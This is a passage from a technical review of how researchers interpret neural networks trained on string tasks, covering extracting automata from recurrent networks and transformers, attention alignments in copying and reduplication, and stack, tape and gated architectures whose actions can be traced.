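Ginn and colleagues attribute the poor pronunciation scores mainly to letters whose sound depends on what follows. English "c" sounds like k in "cat" and like s in "cent", but a network that reads left to right must output a sound before it reads the next letter. Inflection is less affected because the tags come first in the input.

One remedy is to delay the output, so that the machine writes nothing when it reads "c" and two sounds when it reads the next letter. This works only if the deciding letter always comes within a fixed distance, so it does not work for the adder that starts from the most significant digit. The other remedy is a bimachine, which combines the states of one automaton reading from the left and another reading from the right. It would extend the method from sequential to rational functions.

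Alignment also causes errors. "Rite" has four letters and four phonetic symbols, so the program pairs them one to one. This matches "t" with the second half of the vowel and the silent "e" with the sound t.

Inflection has a similar difficulty at the end of a word. After merging, the machine writes "ns" when it reads the last letter of "run", but in "runt" it should write only "n" at that point, even though it has read the same symbols. The serial adder avoids this problem with an end marker, and an inflection machine could do the same. Neither explanation obviously accounts for Swahili.

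### Accurate machines and faithful ones

Extraction began as a way of interpreting networks. Giles, Miller and colleagues trained second-order networks on examples of small grammars in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Giles and Omlin later divided each coordinate of the hidden state into equal intervals, which split the space into boxes, and treated every occupied box as a state of an automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this on GRUs with at least 50 hidden units in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. It often gave more than 60,000 states and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

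Other researchers changed the network to make extraction easier. Das and Mozer clustered the hidden states during training, assuming that each was a noisy copy of one of finitely many true states. *Opening the AI black box* describes a program that searches for the smallest network that can solve a task, simplifies its weights, and then writes Python code. The program produced correct code for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve from examples.

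Ginn and colleagues belong with this second group, and say that accuracy matters more to them than interpretation. Several of their steps can make the machine more accurate than the network it came from. They take the outputs for training words from the data rather than from the network, they delete rare transitions, and they usually try 100 extraction settings and keep the one that does best on held-out words. They report neither the network's own accuracy nor how often it agrees with the machine. Their Cebuano transducer has 280 states and is as accurate as the handmade one, which has 30. Without an agreement rate, readers can't tell whether the 250 extra states come from the network or from the extraction.

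Weiss and colleagues measured agreement with the network directly. They used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by putting two kinds of question to a teacher, and made the trained network the teacher. L* runs the network on a string to find out whether the string belongs to the language. It checks a proposed automaton by comparing it with a rough division of the network's hidden states into regions. If the two disagree about a string, the network's output on that string shows which is wrong. L* corrects the automaton if the error is there. Otherwise the division is too coarse, and a classifier splits one region in two. Ginn and colleagues based their splitting step on this one.

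The method also works on gated networks. Weiss and colleagues trained nine GRUs on random ten-state automata. Eight of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states and one had 155, and on average they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of strings, even at a length of 1,000. More usefully, the method exposes errors. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found strings with no @ sign that the LSTM accepted.

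### Merging states, and training for longer

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start from a tree of strings, as OSTIA does, but label it with the network's answers. They merge two states only if the network gives the same answer at both and its hidden states there point in almost the same direction. With 300 strings, they recovered the correct automaton in every run for six of the seven Tomita languages and in three of five runs for the seventh. They used Elman networks, and the six languages included both on which Wang and colleagues had failed with that design. The earlier failures may therefore come from training, since Wang and colleagues gave their networks the correct answer only at the end of each string, while Merrill and Tsilivis gave it after every symbol.

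Merrill and Tsilivis also needed far fewer strings to extract the right automaton after 20 passes through the data than after two, even though the networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes. The number of states left after merging tended to fall as training continued. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how closely they resemble a finite-state machine.

They suggest that the weights keep growing, which pushes every tanh output towards +1 or −1 and leaves only finitely many possible hidden states. This can't be the whole explanation, because Van Rossem and Saxe saw hidden states merge in a network whose units can't saturate in this way, since they output zero for negative inputs and have no upper limit. The pull they describe between nearby states does not require bounded outputs.

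### Transformers

A transformer does not pass a state from one symbol to the next, so it is unclear what its states would be. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer's answers and final activations, then used the method of Weiss and colleagues to extract an automaton from the recurrent network. The automaton matched the transformer perfectly on languages that the transformer had learned perfectly.

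Their parity result shows the weakness of extracting an automaton from an imitation of the transformer. The transformer was right on 50.1% of strings, which is chance, and the imitation agreed with it on 49.9%. The automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6%, so it can have agreed with the imitation on only about half. The transformer probably gave the same answer to almost every string, which even a one-state automaton can match.

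Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the transformer's own activations just before its output layer as the state, instead of relying on an imitation. They trained small transformers on 32-symbol strings and tested them on the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings. Three of their tasks show how much accuracy and faithfulness can differ. In the first, the transformer tracks a walker on two squares who stays put when told to step off the edge.

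| Task | Transformer correct | Automaton agrees with transformer | Target automaton extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker on two squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 runs |
| Parity | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 runs |
| Strings of 1s, trained on valid strings only | 0% | 100% | 0 of 3 runs |

On parity, the method twice returned the correct two-state machine from transformers that failed on longer strings. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and the search checks short strings first, so it stopped before it reached an error. This is the kind of illusion Kolen described in recurrent networks. In the last task, the transformers never saw an invalid string in training. The extracted automaton had no rejecting state and was wrong about the language, but it matched the transformers' behaviour exactly.

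Even perfect agreement with an automaton is weaker evidence about a transformer's computation than about a recurrent network's, because a transition in the automaton can correspond to a step the recurrent network performs. Adriaensen and Maene point out that a transformer computes its final activations from the whole string. Their automaton can predict the transformer's answers without describing the steps that produce them.

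## Attention as a record of alignment in copying, reversing and reduplicating strings

Ginn, Palmer and Hulden needed a separate program to pair input letters with output letters before they could train a network. A network with attention can learn the pairing along with the task, and a researcher can print that pairing as a grid of numbers. The grid looks like a record of which input letter the network read before it wrote each output letter. How much the grid reveals about the algorithm depends on what else the hidden states contain.

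### From hidden states to a matrix

In an encoder-decoder network, an encoder reads the whole input and produces a hidden state at each position. A decoder then writes the output one symbol at a time, with its own hidden state at each step. In the oldest design, the decoder receives only the encoder's last hidden state, so one vector must hold the entire input. Attention gives the decoder access to all the encoder's states.

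At output step s, the network scores every input position t by comparing the decoder's state with the encoder's state at t. The simplest score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is high when both are long and point the same way. Softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight(s, t) = exp(score(s, t)) / Σᵤ exp(score(s, u)).

The decoder receives the average of the encoder's states under these weights and uses it to choose a symbol. The weights for all steps form a matrix with a row for each output step and a column for each input position. If each row puts nearly all its weight on one column, the matrix assigns one source letter to each output letter. For the input "pat", with letters at positions 1, 2 and 3, the most direct procedure for each task gives these sources:

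| Task | Output | Source of each output letter | Shape in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | pat | 1, 2, 3 | a diagonal |
| Reversal | tap | 3, 2, 1 | a diagonal running the other way |
| Repeating the whole word | patpat | 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 | two diagonals, one below the other |
| Repeating the first two letters | papat | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 | a short diagonal above a full one |

### Repeating all or part of a word

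Linguists call the last two tasks reduplication, and many languages use it in their grammar. Indonesian turns *wanita* ("woman") into *wanitawanita* ("women"), and Sundanese turns *guyon* ("to jest") into *guguyon* ("to jest repeatedly"). Repeating whole words of any length requires a two-way transducer, but a one-way transducer can repeat a part of limited size.

Nelson, Dolatian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing RNN Encoder-Decoder Generalization of Subregular Functions using Reduplication*, trained recurrent encoder-decoders on both kinds. They generated 10,000 word pairs for each pattern, trained on 7,000 and tested on the rest. In some patterns the network had to repeat the whole word or its first two sounds. In others it had to repeat the first two syllables, with the copy placed either at the front of the word or at the end, as in Koryak *qangaqan* from *qanga* ("fire"). The syllable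 patterns are harder because the network must identify vowels and syllable endings, and the copied part can be 2 to 10 sounds long.

The small language in their tests had 10 sounds and words of 3 to 9 sounds, while the large one had 26 sounds and words of 3 to 15. The table gives the share of unseen words the network got right.

| Pattern | Network | No attention, small | No attention, large | Attention, small | Attention, large |
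|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two syllables, at the front | Elman | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| First two syllables, at the front | GRU | 78.7% | 23.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Whole word | Elman | 4.6% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Whole word | GRU | 70.5% | 21.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Nelson and colleagues then compared the attention matrices with transducers. For any transducer, one can record the position of the input letter it was reading when it wrote each output letter. To turn "pat" into "papat", a one-way machine writes "p" and stores it, writes "apa" when it reads "a", and finishes with "t", so the positions are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3. A two-way machine copies "pa", returns to the start, and copies "pat", so the positions are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. The two lists differ only at the second "p". The network's attention for that letter fell on the input "p", as in the two-way machine.

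The decoder resembles a two-way transducer in where it gets each letter, but not in how it reaches that letter. A two-way transducer moves its head back over the word one letter at a time, writing nothing on the way. The decoder jumps back in a single step, and the attention matrix has no rows for the movement back. The accuracy scores don't show that the decoder uses a two-way method either, because a one-way machine with enough states could store every word of up to 15 sounds.

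### Strings longer than those in training

Longer strings are a better test of whether a network has learned to copy in general. Wang (2023), in *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models*, trained encoder-decoders on random strings of 6 to 15 letters, with 1,000 strings of each length. The tasks were copying, reversal, repeating the whole string, and quadratic copying, which repeats a string as many times as it has letters (abc becomes abcabcabc). One test used new strings of the same lengths, and the other used strings of 1 to 5 and 16 to 30 letters. The table shows the share of outputs that were entirely correct, as a range over Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs, with each score the best of three runs.

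| Task | Attention, lengths 6–15 | Attention, other lengths | No attention, lengths 6–15 | No attention, other lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100.0% | 25.5–37.4% | 42.8–77.6% | 0.0–10.4% |
| Reversal | 99.9–100.0% | 23.5–40.1% | 88.5–99.6% | 12.4–23.9% |
| Repeating the string | 99.6–99.8% | 20.3–42.3% | 5.6–55.2% | 0.0–6.2% |
| Quadratic copying | 2.0–73.9% | 1.4–8.2% | 0.6–38.0% | 0.0–0.9% |

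Each unseen length makes up a twentieth of the second test, so even the best score, 42.3%, is equivalent to getting about eight of the 20 lengths right. Networks did better on lengths that fell in a gap between training lengths. In a preliminary experiment on copying and reversal, Wang used strings of lengths 11 to 30 and 41 to 60 to train networks with attention. The networks handled lengths 31 to 40 correctly but failed above 60.

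Without attention, reversal was easier than copying, although a one-way transducer can copy but cannot reverse. The decoder starts from the encoder's last state, and in reversal it must first write the letter the encoder has just read. Wang's results also qualify Nelson and colleagues' conclusion that attention was necessary in their simulations. An Elman network without attention scored 5.6% on repeating unseen strings of familiar lengths, but 84.9% with three times as much data and training time.

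Quadratic copying produced a more misleading failure. The Elman network with attention got only 2.0% of whole outputs right, yet much of each output was correct. Wang compared its output with 40 copies of the input, regardless of the input's length. The network matched 96.2% of this target on average, counting correct symbols from the start, while the GRU and LSTM never passed 26.8%. The Elman network had learned to repeat its input without counting the copies. Its attention matrix would probably still show tidy diagonals, since the reading order is the same whether or not the network stops in the right place.

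### What makes the diagonal

Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, examined how such patterns arise. They split every hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = time part + input part + remainder.

The time part is the average hidden state at a given step over many inputs, so it depends only on position. To get the input part, the researchers subtracted the time part from every state and averaged the results for each symbol. The remainder contains everything else, such as information about earlier symbols. A dot-product score between a decoder state and an encoder state is then the sum of nine products, one for each pairing of parts, so the researchers could measure which products matter.

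The first task was to replace each letter with its number in the alphabet, so that B, A, C, A, D becomes 2, 1, 3, 1, 4. The attention score came almost entirely from the product of the encoder's and decoder's time parts. As the encoder read the string, its time parts traced a rough circle, and the decoder's time parts traced a matching one. The two were best aligned at equal steps, which produces a diagonal attention pattern whatever the letters are. The input part translated the letter. For "A", it pointed in the direction that the output layer associates with "1". When the output had to be reversed, one of the two paths flipped, so the decoder's first step lined up with the encoder's last.

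Sorting letters alphabetically requires a different mechanism, because the position of the next letter depends on the letters themselves. The time parts contributed almost nothing in this task, and the score came mainly from the decoder's remainder and the encoder's input part.

The time parts may explain Wang's results. If a network aligns its steps by time, strings of 31 to 40 letters use only steps covered by training on 60 letters, but the 61st letter needs a step the network never trained on. This is a conjecture, since Wang did not split the hidden states this way.

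Two networks can compute the same function with different attention. Aitken and colleagues trained networks to turn commands into actions, such as "run twice" into RUN RUN. In the recurrent network, the encoder state at "twice" closely resembled the state at the verb before it, so the decoder could read RUN from there. A second network had attention and position information but no recurrent connections, so its state at "twice" contained nothing about the verb. In this network, "twice" lowered the attention score at its own position, which shifted the weight to the verb. Both networks got at least 98% of the output words right. The analysis split each attention score into a sum of nine products, but it explained less for English-to-French translation, where no single product dominated.

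### Models that choose one letter at a time

Ordinary, or "soft", attention averages the encoder's states and makes one prediction from the mixture. A hard alignment model assumes that each output letter comes from exactly one input position, which the model does not observe. It makes a separate prediction for each possible position and weights each prediction by the probability of its position. Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell (2018), in *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, found an efficient way to train such a model exactly.

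The probability of an output string is a sum over every possible alignment. The Micronesian language Pingelapese turns *mejr* into *mejmejr*, which has seven letters that could each come from any of four positions, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 alignments. In this model the choice of position for one letter does not depend on the positions chosen for earlier letters, only on the letters already written. The sum therefore factorises, as ac + ad + bc + bd factorises into (a + b)(c + d):

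p(output) = Πᵢ Σⱼ p(letter i comes from position j) · p(letter i, given position j).

Seven sums of four terms replace one sum of 16,384 terms. This doesn't work if the network feeds the result of each attention step into its next decoder state, as many designs do, because each alignment choice then affects later ones.

On inflection in 51 languages, larger models of this type got 93.6% of words right, against 92.2% for soft attention and 92.8% for a hard model trained on randomly sampled alignments. Wu and Cotterell (2019), in *Exact Hard Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, then stopped the alignment from moving backwards. Each aligned position now depends on the one before, so the algorithm keeps a running total for every input position, which multiplies its running time by the input's length. Accuracy on inflection rose from 93.8% to 94.4%. Their model also beat systems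 that took fixed alignments from a separate program, as Ginn and colleagues do. Wu and Cotterell attribute this advantage to learning the alignment and the task together.

This restriction matches the left-to-right reading of a one-way transducer, so the alignment for *mejmejr* could not return to the first "m". The model might still write the word correctly, because its decoder can store the start of the word. Its encoder also reads the input in both directions, so the state at one position can contain information about every letter. Even a hard alignment therefore shows which state the decoder used, but not which letters affected that state.

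### What attention can compute in principle

Strobl and colleagues prove which string functions certain transformers can compute. These transformers use a different kind of hard attention, which involves no probabilities. In the "unique-hard" version, each position attends only to the position with the highest score, and ties go to the leftmost or rightmost. Transformers of this kind that can tell only which positions lie to the left and right compute exactly the aperiodic rational functions. A machine is aperiodic if, when any string is repeated, further repetitions eventually stop changing its state. The two-state adder is aperiodic because each column either sets the carry or leaves it unchanged, but the two-state machine for parity is not, because each additional 1 flips its state.

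The proof shows how attention can replace step-by-step memory. Any aperiodic one-way transducer is equivalent to a chain of two-state machines in which each symbol either sets the state or leaves it unchanged. An attention head can therefore find the state at any position by looking up only the most recent symbol that set it. In an adder, this is the nearest lower column that generates or blocks a carry. Conversely, a transducer can imitate such a head by storing the value at the last matching position.

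Reversing and doubling a string are not rational functions, so these transformers cannot compute them. Strobl and colleagues therefore add arithmetic on positions, which is enough for every aperiodic regular function. One of their programs reverses each stretch between two bars, turning |ab|cde| into |ba|edc|. For each position, the program finds the previous bar and the next bar, and copies the symbol at

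previous bar + next bar − own position.

Counting from 0, "c" is at position 4, between bars at positions 3 and 7, so the symbol at position 3 + 7 − 4 = 6, "e", replaces it. A transformer with "average-hard" attention, which splits its weight equally between tied positions, can run such programs if its position vectors have a suitable form. It can also compute every aperiodic polyregular function, including a version of quadratic copying.

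These theorems show that suitable weights exist for transformers that produce the whole output at once. Training may not find those weights, and the softmax attention in ordinary networks only approximates hard attention.

### A pointer with known weights

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, write a transformer's weights directly in code instead of training them. One task was to reverse the order of three three-letter words, so that "cat_dog_pig=" is followed by "pig_dog_cat". The best model has one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward layer.

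The head works as a pointer. At output step i, counting from 0, it computes the position to copy, with prompt positions counted from 1:

q = 9 + i − 8w, where w is i divided by 4 and rounded down.

Each position k gets the score −(q − k)², which is 0 at the correct position, k = q, and negative everywhere else. The head reads only from the position with the highest score.

| Output steps | Positions copied | Symbols there |
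|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | p, i, g, = |
| 4 to 7 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | d, o, g, _ |
| 8 to 10 | 1, 2, 3 | c, a, t |

The equals sign appears where the model needs an underscore, and the weights make the model treat the two symbols the same. Each value is a single number that identifies the symbol, and the output layer picks the symbol whose number is closest. Strobl and colleagues use the same kind of lookup in their proof. They expand −(q − k)² to 2qk − k² − q² and drop the q² because it is the same for every k.

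The model was right on all 2,000 hidden test examples, although Mehta and colleagues warn that perfect scores on their tests do not guarantee correct outputs for every input. In this case, we can tell from the formula that the model is right for any letters in this format, because the pointer depends only on the output step. It would go wrong with four-letter words, because the constants assume three-letter words. Strobl and colleagues' program doesn't have this limit, since it finds the bars in the input.

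Mehta and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions captured their models. A fresh session of the language model rebuilt each model from a description of at most 200 words. On algorithmic tasks, all the rebuilt models scored 100%, as did models built without a description. Accuracy was therefore no evidence that the descriptions were right. Size was better evidence, because the rebuilt models had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while models built without a description had 2,043 times as many.

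### From a clean diagonal to an algorithm

In the word-reversal model, the attention matrix shows exactly where each output symbol comes from, because each value contains only the symbol at its own position and the output depends only on those values. Trained networks need not meet either condition. For example, the encoder state at "twice" contained information about the verb before it, so a network can use the verb even when its attention matrix shows attention to "twice".

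A missing diagonal is also poor evidence that a network has no alignment. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a "bottleneck" transformer for tasks such as reversing a sequence of letters. Its decoder can attend only to the first input token, so all the weight in its cross-attention matrix falls in one column whatever the task. The encoder's attention can gather all the letters into that token's state beforehand, so any alignment must lie elsewhere in the network.

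A clean diagonal shows that the decoder's state at each step matches the encoder's state at one position much better than those at other positions. If the encoder reads only from left to right, its state at position 1 can contain only the first letter, so a decoder that attends there before writing the second "p" of "papat" has access to that "p". But the decoder may instead use a "p" kept in its own hidden state.

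Activation patching could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would run the network on "kat" and save the encoder's state at position 1, then run it on "pat" and substitute the saved state for the original only while the decoder writes the third letter. If the decoder reads that letter from position 1, the output should change from "papat" to "pakat". If the output stays "papat", the letter came from somewhere else. The same swap at position 2 would test for the one-way method, in which the state at "a" also supplies the "p".

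A further swap would test whether the network uses the time parts to find the position. If it does, exchanging the time parts of positions 1 and 3 during the third step should make the decoder read "t" and write "patat". Nelson and colleagues ran no such tests. Their comparison with networks that lack attention shows that attention helps a network learn reduplication, but the only evidence that trained networks read like a two-way transducer is the attention plots of a few words.

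## Stacks, modules and gates whose actions can be read step by step

An attention plot shows which state a decoder attended to, but not what information the network used from it. Some networks are built so that they must choose an explicit action at every step, such as pushing a number onto a stack or calling a routine. The list of actions for one input is called a trace, and a researcher can read it like a program's log.

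### Ten stacks and a carry

A stack is a memory that gives access only to its top entries. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, attached several stacks to a recurrent network. At each step the network computes probabilities for pushing a new value onto each stack and for popping the top value off it. The new top entry is a mixture of the two outcomes:

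top = p(push) · new value + p(pop) · value below the old top.

Some versions add a third action that leaves the stack unchanged. Mixing the actions by probability lets gradient descent train the network, and when one probability is close to 1, the stack behaves like an ordinary one. Joulin and Mikolov switched off the recurrent connections in their experiments on simple algorithms, so the network could store information only in the stacks.

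In one of their tasks, the network reads n a's followed by 2n b's and has to predict when the b's end. In a run with six a's, stack 1 grows with each a and shrinks as the b's arrive. At the second b, the network pushes 0.56 onto stack 2, then pushes a value near 0 at each of the next five b's. Stack 1 is then empty, and the network starts popping stack 2. After five pops, 0.56 is back on top, twelve b's have passed, and the network correctly predicts an a.

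For binary addition, the network reads a sum such as "101+1=" and writes the answer from the lowest digit up, so 110 becomes "011". It has 100 hidden units and ten stacks. Joulin and Mikolov worked out what the main stacks do in one trained network:

- Stack 1 tracks whether the network is reading the first number, reading the second or writing the answer.
- Stack 6 holds the first number, which the network first stores on stacks 3 and 5 and then copies.
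- Stack 3 holds the second number, and stack 4 records its length as a one followed by zeros.
- Stack 5 holds the carry while the network writes the answer, switching between a state for 0 and a state for 1.

Reversing the answer suits this memory, because the last digit pushed is the first one popped. For 101 + 1, these roles give the following steps:

| Output step | First number (stack 6) | Second number (stack 3) | Carry in (stack 5) | Digit written |
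|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | none left | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | none left | 0 | 1 |

Stack 5 does the same job as the carry neuron in an Elman network, but the stack network also has to store both numbers because they arrive one after the other.

The two numbers together had fewer than 20 digits in training and up to 60 in testing. Some runs generalised to the longer sums while others overfitted, so accuracy varied more between runs than on the other tasks. The list of roles therefore describes one successful network. It is also an interpretation of a trace, and activation patching on stack 5 would be a stronger test of it.

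### Tapes and clocks

Delétang and colleagues found that a network with a stack could not learn to add. On sums longer than those in training, the best of ten runs got 52.7% of the digits right. Guessing gives 50%, and a network with a tape got 100%. Their stack network had only one stack, which probably explains the difference from Joulin and Mikolov's result. Two stacks can imitate a tape, with one holding everything to the left of the reading head and the other everything to the right.

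They also found some traces easier to read than others. When reversing a string, the stack network pushed every symbol until the input ended and then popped them all. When duplicating a string, the tape network blended two actions in a single step, jumping along the tape and writing in place. Delétang and colleagues could still recognise the outline of a copying procedure, but the blended actions made the trace harder to read, and they called the mechanism less interpretable.

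In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) avoid blended actions by testing a version of their network that always makes one definite move. Its memory consists of three "clocks", counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps. The controller, a GRU, can move or reset the clocks but does not receive their readings. At each step it receives only what it recorded the last time a clock was at its current reading or within two steps of it. In every network trained to reverse strings, a clock moved forward once for each input symbol and back once for each output symbol, which is how a stack works.

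This account of the algorithm predicts its errors. If a clock repeats after L steps, a network reversing n random bits should get the first L answers right and half of the rest, for an accuracy of

(L + ½(n − L)) / n.

For example, it is 80% when L = 60 and n = 100. He and Wu swapped the clocks after training, without retraining the controller, and the measured accuracy stayed within 0.27 percentage points of this curve on average. This supports the account better than a plot of the clock readings alone, because a network that used the clocks differently would be unlikely to fail in the same places.

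Binary addition was harder to learn from short examples. According to He and Wu's analysis, inputs of nine symbols are enough to cover every situation a correct adder will face. Yet networks trained on sums of up to ten symbols fitted all of them with a different rule, which failed on longer sums, more often in the higher digits. Networks trained on sums of up to twenty symbols correctly added between 99.2% and 100% of pairs of hundred-bit numbers.

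### Controllers that call modules

Stack actions are very small steps, so a reader has to work out that a group of them adds a column. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained an LSTM to call named programs instead. For addition, it works on a scratch pad with four rows for the two numbers, the carries and the answer. The LSTM receives the digit at a pointer in each row and chooses which program to call next.

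Reed and de Freitas print the trace for 96 + 125. In the ones column, the program ADD1 writes 1 and calls CARRY, which writes a 1 in the carry row one place to the left. LSHIFT then moves all four pointers left. In the tens column ADD1 writes 2 and calls CARRY again. In the hundreds column it writes 2 without calling CARRY, and the sum is 221.

The trace is easy to follow because Reed and de Freitas trained the network on complete traces of the schoolbook method, and it shows that the network learned that method. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, the network made no mistakes at any length they tested, up to 3,000 digits. The layout of the problem may explain much of this success on longer sums, since an ordinary recurrent network given aligned digits from the lowest column up, and twice as many examples, generalised to just over 2,000 digits.

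Later researchers stopped supplying the traces. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2016) describes controllers trained with Q-learning to move over tapes and grids. Q-learning estimates how much future reward each action will bring. *Towards Modular Algorithm Induction* (2020) describes a system called Main, which also learns by reinforcement from input-output pairs. At each step its controller chooses a module, the tape positions the module reads and the position it writes to. The controller has no memory of its own, but a second tape, the history tape, marks the positions it used most recently.

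For addition, the controller can call two modules. Sum adds two digits and writes the last digit of the result, and SumInc does the same with 1 added. Neither writes a carry, but the controller can work it out from the previous column's digits and the module it used there. It calls SumInc after a generating column, Sum after a blocking column, and the same module again after a passing column.

| Column of 275 + 128 | Digits | Evidence for a carry | Module | Digit written |
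|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 5, 8 | none, as this is the first column | Sum | 3 |
| Tens | 7, 2 | 5 + 8 is at least 10 | SumInc | 0 |
| Hundreds | 2, 1 | 7 + 2 is 9, and the last module was SumInc | SumInc | 4 |

The sequence of modules therefore serves the same function as the two-state adder's carry bit. The tape, unlike Reed and de Freitas's scratch pad, contains no written carry.

Learning this policy was unreliable, and at most one run in ten could add numbers of length 100. An outside oracle also told the system when to halt, so a correct trace does not show that the controller could recognise the end of the sum.

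A more recent design also drops the readable names. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a network that runs a program one token at a time, using the same execution network at every step. The trace still separates the steps, but the tokens are learned, so someone has to find out what each one does.

### Gates that hold a position until its turn

An ordinary transformer layer updates every position at once, so nothing in its design marks the moment when a particular operation happens. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, changed the transformer so that each position can wait until its operands are ready. All layers share the same weights, which makes every operation available at every step. After attention and the feed-forward network have produced an updated state for a position, a copy gate decides how much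 of it to use:

new state = g · update + (1 − g) · old state.

Here g contains one number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the state. When these numbers are all 0, the layer leaves the position unchanged. The gate is computed from the result of the attention step, so whether a position changes can depend on other positions. Csordás and colleagues start training with the gates almost closed, at about 0.05.

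Their second change, geometric attention, favours the nearest match. Each position first gives every other position a separate match probability. The attention weight is then

weight = match probability × probability that no closer position matches.

If two positions each match with probability 0.9, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A learned term can also restrict the lookup to positions on the left or to positions on the right. An adder could use the same kind of lookup to find an incoming carry.

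Csordás and colleagues tested the network on compositional table lookup. There are eight symbols, written as three-bit strings, and nine functions, each a random one-to-one table. The input "b a d 101" asks for b(a(d(101))). Suppose that d turns 101 into 010, a turns 010 into 111 and b turns 111 into 001. Leaving out layers that only prepare the computation, the gates and attention then work like this:

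| Step | Gate that opens | Position it attends to | Result stored there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 101 | 010 |
| 2 | a | d | 111 |
| 3 | b | a | 001 |
| 4 | final position | b | 001, the answer |

In the example Csordás and colleagues plot, the gates open one after another in this way. Each function's position attends to its right-hand neighbour, but the attention becomes sharp only once the neighbour has its result. The gates show more than an attention plot does, because a position whose gate is still closed can't yet have applied its function.

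The networks were trained on chains of one to five functions and tested on chains of nine or ten. In the forward order, as in "101 d a b", the functions are written in the order they are applied. Guessing gives 12.5% accuracy.

| Network | Forward order | Backward order |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 22% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer with shared layers | 13% | 12% |
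| The same with relative positions | 23% | 13% |
| The same with relative positions and copy gate | 99% | 19% |
| The same with geometric attention, no gate | 16% | 15% |
| Neural Data Router (geometric attention and gate) | 100% | 100% |

The bidirectional LSTM does as well because one of its directions always matches the order of computation. On nested arithmetic, where computation starts from the innermost brackets, it got 82% of the deeper expressions right, while the Neural Data Router got 98%.

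The number of layers the network needs is separate evidence that it applies about one function per layer. On chains of nine or ten functions, it scored 100% and 99% in the two orders with 12 layers, 75% and 62% with 10 layers, and less than 25% with 8 layers. All three versions were perfect on chains of familiar length. A network that could combine several functions in one layer on long chains would not need the extra depth. The Neural Data Router can also run independent parts of a problem at the same time. In a plotted example with nested lists, it found the largest number in one list while finding the median of another.

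### Routes hidden in the weights

Ordinary recurrent networks have no stacks or copy gates to watch. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, try to recover their routing from the weights alone. They treat the network as a graph in which each weight is a connection. A signal that enters m steps before the final output has to cross the input weights once, the recurrent weights m times and the output weights once. The combined strength of all such routes, or walks, is the matrix product

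input weights × (recurrent weights)ᵐ × output weights.

For each value of m, the product shows how strongly each input connects to each output after that delay.

Sharma and colleagues trained networks for five time steps on 16 noisy inputs in four groups, with each group's average as the target. In one version, the signal arrived only at the first, third and fifth steps, and the other steps contained pure noise. The products for delays of 0, 2 and 4 steps showed the four groups clearly. The pattern mostly vanished for delays of 1 and 3 steps, which carry only noise, but weak traces remained because the walks for signal and noise delays cross the same recurrent weights.

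They also trained networks to output differences, running sums and running products of the group averages. For each task they summed the walks of all lengths, giving longer ones less weight, and compared the result with the best possible map from inputs to outputs. The correlations ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, against 0.03 to 0.24 for the recurrent weights alone. The recurrent weights are a weak baseline, however, because renumbering the hidden units changes them without changing what the network computes, so there is little reason to expect them to line up with the inputs and outputs.

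This method differs from reading gates mainly in that it uses no input. It describes the routes available in a network, which are the same for every example, whereas a gate trace shows what happened on one example. Whether a carry gets through a column depends on the digits in that column, so a fixed map can at most show that one column is able to influence another. The map also leaves out the nonlinearity in each hidden unit, which a network needs to distinguish a column total of 1 from a total of 2. The tests did not examine these limits, because the "addition" task adds averages and has no digits or carries.

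### Operations inside a module

Even a perfect trace may not explain how an operation is computed. In the Neural Data Router, the gates show when the position of d changes and which symbol it has read, but a feed-forward network does the lookup. The trace would be the same whether that network stored eight separate entries for d or had found a rule that covers several of them. Similarly, Reed and de Freitas's LSTM receives 9, 2 and a carry of 1 and writes 2 within one call to ADD1. Main avoids the problem only because its designers supplied Sum and SumInc.

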